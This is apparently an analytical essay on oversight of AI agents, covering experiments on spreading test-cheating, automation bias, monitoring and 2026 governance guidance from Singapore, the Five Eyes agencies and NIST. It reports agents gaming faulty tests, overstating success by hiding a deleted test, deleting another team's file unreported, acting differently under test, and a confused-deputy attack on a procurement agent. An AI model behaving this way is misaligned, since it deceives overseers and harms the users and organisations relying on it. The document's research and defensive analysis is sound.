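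Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Nothing was labelled "accepted", but 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour still cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A deployer who had tested a single agent would have measured a 7% cheating rate and might have thought it tolerable.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to other work, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Deployers should not assume that 94% of shopping assistants would copy a bad order, but they should find out what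 their own agents do when they can read each other's work.

Some evidence comes from a less controlled Google DeepMind experiment, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted ones. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% did, and false proofs spread through the library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak adds that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others, but had no tools to stop the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation is more cautious about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it considers it unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

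Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The equivalent for a fleet of shopping assistants would be to mark an order complete when the grocer confirms delivery, not when the assistant reports success. This is a job for the deployer, who controls what the agents share.

Groups also weaken interruptibility, because stopping the first agent that cheats leaves its work in the record, where others can still read it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Early warnings worked better. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no honest teammate had posted a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. To stop a problem in a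 group, the deployer must be able to withdraw shared material as well as halt agents.

Attributability has a similar gap. A deployer can't tell from an agent's identifier that the agent was imitating another agent's work, and can trace the cause only if it has logged what each agent read.

### Approval by people who have stopped reading

Human approval becomes a weaker check as agents improve. An agent that works for longer generates more requests, and people check requests less carefully when they come from a system that is usually right. Psychologists documented this tendency, called automation bias, long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events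 that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

Users of current agents become less likely to approve each action individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

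Judging by the second figure, many of these users seem to have replaced approval with supervision. They watch and step in when something looks wrong, so the first figure, which could be read as complacency, may not be a sign of it. Supervision is reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It would be a bad approach for an assistant with a credit card, because the user may notice a mistaken flight booking only after the airline has taken the money.

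The minimum review times that Shavit and colleagues suggested might help with one large payment, but they would make approving fifty small requests too slow. It is better to require approval only for actions that are costly and hard to reverse. The main decision then passes from the user who clicks "approve" to the deployer who chooses which actions need approval. The deployer also has to limit total spending.

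### Legibility and automatic monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check on what models do. One reason is that models can accomplish more without writing their reasoning down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for that model when it has to answer without visible reasoning. The same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028.

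An agent could now compare three grocers, a task that might take a person ten minutes, and leave no reasoning for the user to read, or leave an account that had little to do with its choice. This further weakens the practice of having users read an agent's reasoning. Shavit and colleagues were already wary of written reasoning in 2023.

The ledger of actions has held up better, provided the deployer's software writes it and the agent does not. Agents' own summaries are less dependable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, or some 170 sessions. In one milder-looking example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. A user who reads only the closing message would miss this, and at a rate of 2% most users would have little reason to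 suspect it.

The evidence of improvement is strongest for automatic monitoring. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission before the system labelled it, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It caught the rest even though it used the same model as the workers, which often cheated. However, nobody was trying to deceive the reviewer, and a faulty test is easier to check for than an unwise purchase.

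Cheating continued even after it was caught. The rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway. A deployer therefore has to decide what to do after the monitor raises an alarm. It could remove the rejected work from the record, though Vaid did not test whether this stops cheating from spreading.

### Default behaviour and the developer's share

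Differences between models have made it harder to leave out the developer's part. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

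One of the scenarios resembles the situations that the white paper's defaults were meant for. An agent supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A model trained to prefer the least disruptive way of reaching a goal would have left the file alone or asked before deleting it.

The developer's name does not reliably indicate how often a model cheats. Gray Swan's reports on two Google models, dated six days apart, give rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Averages can hide a high rate in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but a deployer whose product resembled that one scenario would face a much higher risk. Results also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in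 Vaid's experiments, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small cheats matter because they predict worse behaviour when more is at stake. Vaid's evidence on this is mixed, and neither of the problems used involved high stakes. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the comparison group.

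Defaults can also fail in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about agents. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They suggest that training only against cheating would leave many users' complaints unaddressed.

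Deployers can compensate for a weak model to some extent. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest set used a few lines of text to list the forbidden behaviour and warn that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under those instructions, and in four models the warnings increased cheating. A deployer that adds such instructions without testing them may therefore get more cheating.

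The reasons Shavit and colleagues gave for leaving out training are still good reasons not to prescribe a training method, but they don't apply to a duty concerning results. A baseline could require a developer to measure how often each new model cheats or oversteps in agent tasks, tell deployers which kinds of task produce the failures, and repeat the tests with every release. This would fill the largest gap in the original list without holding back research.

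A developer could respond by training its models to pass the published tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private partly to prevent this. Keeping evaluators independent is harder. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary that METR published. If developers choose the evaluators and approve what they write, deployers will reasonably give the results less weight.

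Publishing the figures would also add to deployers' duties. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a model with a published cheating rate above 50% could hardly claim that it had no warning, whereas in 2023 it would have had no such figure to consult.

### When a check is no longer worth its cost

Revisions can remove precautions as well as add them. Some checks exist because agents were unreliable, and a more reliable agent may not need them. Shavit and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they asked which kinds of human oversight remain useful once an AI system is also monitoring the agent.

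A rough calculation can help a deployer decide which actions still need review. If an agent makes a mistake with probability *p*, the mistake costs *L*, and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of mistakes, reviewing an action saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average. If the assistant gets one $40 order in a hundred wrong and the user catches half of the errors, each review saves 20 cents. Thirty seconds of the user's time costs 25 cents at $30 an hour, so the deployer can reasonably drop the check. For a $2,000 flight, the same review saves $10. Even if the agent became ten times as reliable, the review would still save $1, so the deployer should keep it.

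A good monitor further lowers the value of human review, because it removes many of the mistakes a person would have caught. Dropping low-value approval requests may make the remaining approvals safer, because people can give each one more attention. This is the strongest reason to think that a baseline would eventually protect users less if practices were only ever added to it.

The result can also be low because the reviewer has stopped reading, which puts *c* close to zero. The approval step is then broken, and the deployer should try to repair it before concluding that the agent doesn't need one. An average also doesn't account for failures that affect many agents at once. A thousand assistants that share a model may all misread the same change to a grocer's website on the same morning, and a check that looked wasteful for each order would have caught the first error.

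Commercial pressure will push deployers to loosen checks whether or not the evidence supports it. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent can succeed on average while failing in rare but important cases, and that firms afraid of falling behind may ignore those cases. Their example was a software company that lets agents write code without supervision because it believes its competitor does. A rule for dropping checks should therefore put the burden of proof on the deployer and require it to test the agents on its own tasks, working together as they will in use.

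The permission should also lapse when the deployer changes the model. Gray Swan's figures for the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. While the permission lasts, a deployer that has stopped reviewing every small order can have a person check a random one in a hundred, and resume reviewing them all if errors rise.

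## Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance

A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers has no mature standard for choosing the checks it needs. In the first half of 2026, government agencies published two guidance documents for such companies. Singapore's IMDA set out a method for deciding how much to delegate. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Neither document is legally binding.

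### Assessing and limiting an agent

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. It extends a more general AI framework from 2020.

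IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and divided the work into four "dimensions". The organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent and limits what the agent can do. It then makes particular people accountable, adds technical controls and tests, and gives users the information and training they need.

In the first dimension, risk depends on how much harm a failure would do (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood). The table applies IMDA's factors to two hypothetical agents in a purchasing department.

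| Factor | Affects | Agent that drafts orders | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | A buyer corrects wrong quantities | A wrong payment costs money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees catalogue prices | Sees contracts and bank details |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Has none | Can send money and data outside |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes drafts only | Makes payments and edits records |
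| Reversibility | Impact | A buyer can delete a draft | The bank may not recover the money |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a fixed procedure | Decides whom to pay and when |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Copies items from a list | Matches invoices to contracts |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads internal data | Reads suppliers' emails |

External systems appear twice because an agent can send confidential data out through them, and hostile instructions can come in. The paying agent is riskier on every line, which would be clear without the list. The list is more useful when the factors conflict. For example, an agent that answers strangers' questions from public documents can do little damage, but many people will have the chance to manipulate it. IMDA gives no weights or cut-off point, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

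After choosing a task, the organisation should give the agent only the tools it needs, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and prepare a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked where necessary to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. Some risk will remain, and IMDA leaves the organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

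### Duties inside the organisation

IMDA illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups. For the agent that pays suppliers, senior leaders would decide whether agents may make payments, what data they may use and how staff should escalate problems. The product team would build the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it. The cybersecurity team would set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Employees who use the agent would attend training, follow the company's policy and report faults.

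This covers most of the work, but it doesn't identify one person who answers for a particular agent. PwC Singapore names such a person in a case study that IMDA added in version 1.5. The firm uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system suits its purpose, and this person remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Naming an owner makes it harder for each of the other groups to assume that another is in charge.

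IMDA also distinguishes two kinds of user. Customers who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it can do and which person to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their work also need training, partly so that they keep the skills the agent would otherwise replace. Version 1.5 describes losing these skills as a threat to business continuity, since staff may no longer know how to do a critical job when the agent fails.

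### Duties that depend on someone else's model

IMDA uses "deployer" only for the organisation that puts an agent to use, even if another company built it. It advises deployers to clarify in their contracts who is responsible for matters such as security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to check that the product has adequate controls, such as separate credentials for each agent and a log of the tools it calls. If the vendor's controls are inadequate, the deployer should look for an alternative, build its own or limit the agent's use, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

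The deploying organisation remains accountable for the agent's actions. IMDA gives little argument for this principle, but its concern about diffuse responsibility suggests a reason. A customer who has lost money needs someone who can't pass the complaint to another party. The deploying organisation is a sensible choice because it selected the task, granted the access and accepted the remaining risk.

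Whether it can fulfil this responsibility without being able to inspect the model is a harder question, but several of the duties IMDA sets out don't require inspection. For example, City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal data to employees who had no right to see it. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel tested this with seven user accounts and four business domains. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about other domains, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

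Permissions and spending limits also work with any model, but a deployer needs the vendor's cooperation to find out why an agent failed. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases it included personal details that the application did not need. The testers read its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew. If the vendor hid these records, a deployer would see the mistake without learning its cause. Even with the records, the deployer might be misled, since IMDA warns that written reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's behaviour.

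Model changes are a more serious problem. IMDA recommends that a model update trigger a review, but a deployer can't review an update it doesn't know about. A contract could require the vendor to give notice, but a small business has little power to negotiate one with a large vendor. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, relies on containment. By default, it confines the agents built into its vendors' products to those vendors' own systems. Smaller firms could copy this rule, but they would have to give up tasks that cross from one system to another.

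A deployer can therefore usually limit how much damage an agent does, but it often can't know how likely the damage is. It is fair to hold the deployer accountable for the access it granted, but less so for not foreseeing a failure that only the model developer has seen. IMDA includes model developers in its diagram of the supply chain but assigns them no duties. In version 1.5, it thanks Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among other contributors, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If model developers had to announce changes to their models, deployers would at least know when to test again.

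### What four months of feedback changed

Version 1.0 was open to comment from the start, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 with the same four dimensions. IMDA added that failure is more likely when an outside party provides or operates the agent, or when the system as a whole is complex. It also now advises deployers to require vendors to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data.

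Version 1.0 had only a short passage on how agents affect each other. In version 1.5, IMDA describes several ways a group of agents can fail even when each one is doing its job. A customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies may watch each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. A company can also accumulate so many agents that nobody keeps track of them, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. Its remedy is a central system that issues every agent's identity and permissions and removes those no longer needed.

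IMDA also gave firmer support to rules that software enforces. A deployer can tell an agent not to use a payment tool, or block the tool so that the agent can't call it. IMDA recommends blocking, especially for higher-risk actions, and refusing an action by default if no human supervisor can be reached. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where another AI model may be the best filter. Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests support the general preference for software-enforced rules, since written warnings against cheating backfired with some models.

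The same tests cast doubt on part of IMDA's new advice about managing changes. IMDA suggests reviewing changes according to their risk. Refining a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy might need a full one, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions might need an immediate new risk assessment. But in Kouremetis's tests, a few lines of instructions prevented most of the cheating, so deleting those lines could bring it back. A deployer should therefore rerun at least its most important tests after changing a prompt, however minor the edit looks.

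In version 1.0, IMDA told organisations to audit human oversight but did not explain how. It now suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low override rate or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically.

These measures are easy to collect but can be misread. If an agent makes a mistake in a fraction *p* of its proposals and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the mistakes, the override rate is *p* × *c*, ignoring good proposals that they wrongly reject. If reviewers reject three of 300 proposals, the override rate is 1%, whether the agent made three mistakes and they caught them all or it made 30 and they missed 27. To tell these cases apart, a deployer could plant known mistakes among the proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

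The other large addition is the case studies, which version 1.0 had only invited. They make the advice more concrete, but the companies are describing their own systems, so the accounts aren't audits. One fits poorly with IMDA's advice on least privilege. Stability Solutions has optimised its 26 internal agents to have access to as much information as possible. The company added stricter controls for its first public-facing agent, including having employees check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. But the internal agents choose which information to pass to the public one, so an error by an internal agent could still expose a secret.

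### An IT help desk with three levels of autonomy

Dayos, an enterprise automation company based in Singapore, provides the clearest example of the framework in use. It replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. According to IMDA, the change took 45 days and reduced licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

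Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

Of every 1,000 tickets, about 600 fall into the first tier, which includes password resets, access requests and questions about the status of a job. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request accepts it or objects, without an engineer's involvement. A reviewer later audits a sample of the agent's decisions. About 300 tickets fall into the second tier, which includes repairing failed connections between systems. The agent examines the logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it takes effect. The agent does not handle the remaining 100, which involve security changes, permission changes or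 new software for live systems. Dayos plans to reconsider some of these when safeguards have improved and worked in real environments.

Engineers who no longer approve password resets can pay more attention to the 300 tickets where a mistake would matter more.

The first tier is probably riskier than Dayos's description suggests. Dayos treats every action in it as reversible, so errors cause no lasting damage. The company can reset a password again or withdraw access, but it can't make someone forget a confidential file they have already read. Asking the employee for confirmation doesn't help if the person making the request is an impostor, who will also confirm it. Dayos audits the sample biweekly. If that means every two weeks, an impostor could keep the access for that long before a reviewer could notice.

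The boundary between tiers also depends on how the agent reads each ticket. People decided that permission changes belong in the third tier and access requests in the first, but the two can look much alike. If the agent mistakes a permission change for an access request, it may skip the approval that Dayos intended. In line with IMDA's preference for enforced rules, Dayos could give the agent credentials that work only for a short list of ordinary resources, so that a misread ticket could not lead to a privileged change.

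### Five kinds of risk

CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the Five Eyes guide on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The guide sorts the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. The agencies' example is the procurement agent described earlier, which an attacker used to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation had given the agent broad access to reduce friction, and other agents gradually came to trust its output. After taking over a minor tool, the attacker sent carefully worded requests that made the agent do things no ordinary user could. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted agent uses its authority for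 someone who lacks it. IMDA's rule that users can't give an agent more permissions than they have would help only in part, because this agent had broad permissions of its own.

Design and configuration risks arise from choices made before launch. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use those old permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

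Behaviour risks include following an instruction too literally or pursuing a goal in a harmful way. An agent whose goal is to keep a computer system running might disable security updates because they require a restart. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to delete files.

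Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. A small planning fault can make agents hand tasks back and forth until they overload the system. Some agents may then produce false information, which others accept as true.

The last category, accountability risk, covers the difficulty of finding out afterwards what went wrong. In the agencies' scenario, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent planned the work, another retrieved the information and a third carried it out. Each kept only part of the record, so investigators can't tell which decision caused the error. Rerunning the task may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt. Logging everything can bury the useful entries in long, repetitive records.

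In the procurement case, the logs are intact but attribute the attacker's actions to a trusted agent. Combining the records would solve the problem in the payment scenario, but it would do little here because the organisation needs to know who was really behind each request. The agencies recommend measures for both problems, including unified logs of what agents send each other and fresh proof of identity before every privileged action.

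### Duties from design to operation

The agencies organise their recommendations by stage and state which readers each stage mainly concerns. They use "operators" to mean the organisations that run agents. The last column of the table shows how each group of measures might have hindered the attack on the procurement agent.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of duties | Possible effect on the attack |
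|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and minimum permissions; build in points where people can intervene | The attacker gains less authority |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Verify outside components; allow only approved tools; test agents in isolation | The company may reject or detect the weak tool |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Analyse likely attacks; start with limited access; keep agents apart and stop them from altering logs | The attacker reaches fewer systems |
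| Operation | Vendors and operators | Check authorisation at every request; require approval for high-impact actions; watch for unusual behaviour | A person can stop the payment |

Any one of these might have prevented the loss, but the agencies recommend several overlapping layers because each can fail. For example, if an attacker compromised the tool after the organisation had verified it, payments would still need approval.

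The Five Eyes guidance divides responsibilities less precisely than IMDA does. Three of its four stages have two main audiences, so a vendor and an operator could each expect the other to check authorisation. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They don't propose who should have that responsibility, whereas IMDA gives it to the deploying organisation. They also don't address any of the four stages to users, and in their scenarios the person giving an agent instructions is usually an attacker. Singapore's framework devotes a whole dimension to users.

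This emphasis is natural for security agencies, and it leads to useful advice that is less prominent in IMDA's framework. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Dayos satisfies this when it assigns types of request to tiers, but arguably not when its agent decides a ticket's type. The agencies also advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which would have stopped the insider in the firewall scenario.

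The agencies' recommendation on approvals looks less secure. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents run on the same model, they may share the weakness that an attacker exploits, so three approvals may add little more protection than one.

### How much to delegate now

IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies agree on most individual precautions, including least privilege, gradual rollout, continuous monitoring and human approval before actions that are hard to reverse. Both also say that some jobs don't need an agent. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed rules may work better, and the Five Eyes agencies suggest considering whether to eliminate a low-value process.

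Under IMDA's framework, an organisation that has taken these precautions may go ahead with a sensitive task if it judges the remaining risk tolerable. But the Five Eyes agencies advise against such tasks for now, however careful the organisation has been.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, and IMDA cites the system as an example of good technical controls. Before each run, the human resources director sets the total the agent may pay out, the employee records it may use and the expense claims it may accept. Specialised hardware blocks anything outside those limits. It also keeps salaries and bank details from the agent, which receives only reference numbers.

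Anyone following the Five Eyes advice would probably not give this job to an agent, because payroll is sensitive and mistakes are costly. Terminal 3 could reply that the agent's own part is not sensitive, since it never sees the data. The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive" precisely enough to determine whether the system qualifies. It may qualify if the terms describe the agent's access, but not if they describe the whole task. Even with these limits, the agent could approve a false expense claim that falls within the permitted amount.

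IMDA argues for going further because it considers agents potentially transformative and believes that organisations can adopt them with greater confidence if they manage the risks properly. It also considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it wants organisations to reserve people's attention for important decisions. A general restriction would exclude well-protected systems along with recklessly deployed ones.

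The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more concerned with the limits of current testing. They argue that existing evaluations can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

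The agencies' roles probably influence these positions too. IMDA promotes Singapore's digital industries as well as regulating them, whereas the Five Eyes agencies protect networks and gain little when a company cuts its payroll costs.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it first appears. IMDA advises against using the open-source agent OpenClaw unmodified for financial transactions or sensitive data, because its default settings are permissive and its security is immature. The Five Eyes agencies advise against high-risk tasks, but their guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions. They may have expected some readers to go further than advised, and they acknowledge that agents already support critical missions in infrastructure and defence.

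Most organisations can't test their agents thoroughly, and for them the Five Eyes advice is the safer default. IMDA's method requires deployers to estimate how likely an agent is to fail, which is what they know least about. They can judge impact much better, because they know which accounts an agent can reach and which actions they can undo. Dayos's three questions all concern impact or the feasibility of review, not the agent's reliability. The result is close to the Five Eyes position, since the agent acts alone only when Dayos considers a mistake minor and reversible. The clearest difference is in the second tier, where the agent prepares moderately serious changes for an engineer to approve. This seems reasonable as long as the engineer really checks them.

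IMDA's approach has another weakness, which better testing would not remove. The organisation deploying an agent decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but that risk may fall on people who have no say in the decision, such as an employee whose salary goes to the wrong account. The contributors IMDA thanks are mostly technology companies, banks and consultancies. They also include government agencies, among them Singapore's Competition and Consumer Commission, but no trade union and no body recognisable as a consumer association. A restriction like the Five Eyes one protects the people who bear the risk without relying on the deployer to give their losses enough weight.

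### Keeping the advice current

Both documents will need frequent revision, but only IMDA has set up a process for it. The agency calls its framework a living document, provides a form for submitting comments and case studies, and updated version 1.5 on 5 June 2026, about two weeks after publishing it. It has not committed to a timetable, so revisions depend on the agency's initiative and on who chooses to comment.

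The Five Eyes agencies set no date for reviewing their guide on agents. In June 2026, less than two months after the guide came out, their leaders jointly warned about the most advanced AI models in a statement that New Zealand's agency published as NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. They cautioned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The guide contains many such assumptions. Canada issued its own edition of the guide in July and last modified it in September, according to the dates on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

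Singapore has begun to consider going beyond advice. In October 2026, Teo announced that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Existing guidelines continue to apply during the review (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The government is also running its own trials of agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

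A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. The release followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. At the same time, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, described in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accredited testers could help small deployers, who may lack the skills to examine an agent themselves, but the testers will also depend on vendors for access to the model.

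AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) reports that in November IMDA extended its advice to people who use personal agents to manage their email or make bookings. The framework had left a gap for these users, because it relies on an organisation to inform and train them, and someone who installs OpenClaw at home has no such organisation. The question of who answers for agents came up in Singapore's parliament that week. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

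## Agreement by industry consensus in NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The United States began by asking for input, whereas IMDA collected comments after writing its framework. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes technical guidance but does not regulate, invited companies and researchers to explain how to secure agents. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to help them write their own standards. Two of NIST's consultations drew more than 1,500 responses. NIST has since published a summary, advice and drafts, but the standards have yet to appear.

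### Three strands and three consultations

The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, divides the work into three parts. The first is helping industry write standards. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines for others to build on. The second is supporting open protocols, the shared rules by which software from different makers exchanges messages. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of these protocols. The third is research into how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security.

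NIST wants organisations to adopt agents with confidence, and agents from different companies to work together. It also wants to cement American dominance of the technology. A critic quoted by the payments news site PYMNTS said that standards follow dominance rather than create it.

The request for information on agent security appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January and asked for case studies and recommendations from people who had built or deployed agents. NIST planned to use the answers for its guidelines and security tests. More than 930 organisations and individuals replied by the March deadline, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

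In the second consultation, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how a company should identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to the person who authorised them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre will build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to them if the responses support the idea.

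The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that runs the initiative, planned its April listening sessions for organisations that buy AI and fit it into their work. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited those in healthcare, finance and education to apply for a limited number of places by describing their difficulties in no more than a page. Stevie Bergman of CAISI said in May that adopters need to be able to judge which system suits them, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

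### Where the submitters disagreed

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that worries about security hold back adoption. Most commenters thought existing cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises some 80 substantive filings. Almost all the submitters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Several argued that a deployer cannot rely on a model to refuse injected instructions, and so needs at least one fixed control outside the model. Two think tanks cited attacks that beat such defences more than 90% of the time.

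There was less agreement about identity. Okta, which sells identity software, wants every agent to have its own full digital identity. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposes a naming service for agents based on those domains. HAI.AI offers its own system of signed messages. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST favours could become the default every other firm has to build against, giving the winner a lasting advantage.

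Submitters also differed over how strongly to isolate an agent. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants each agent to run in its own virtual machine, because agents in containers (a lighter form of isolation) share the host operating system's core. NIST later suggested a tightly controlled container as one acceptable sandbox for an agent on an employee's computer.

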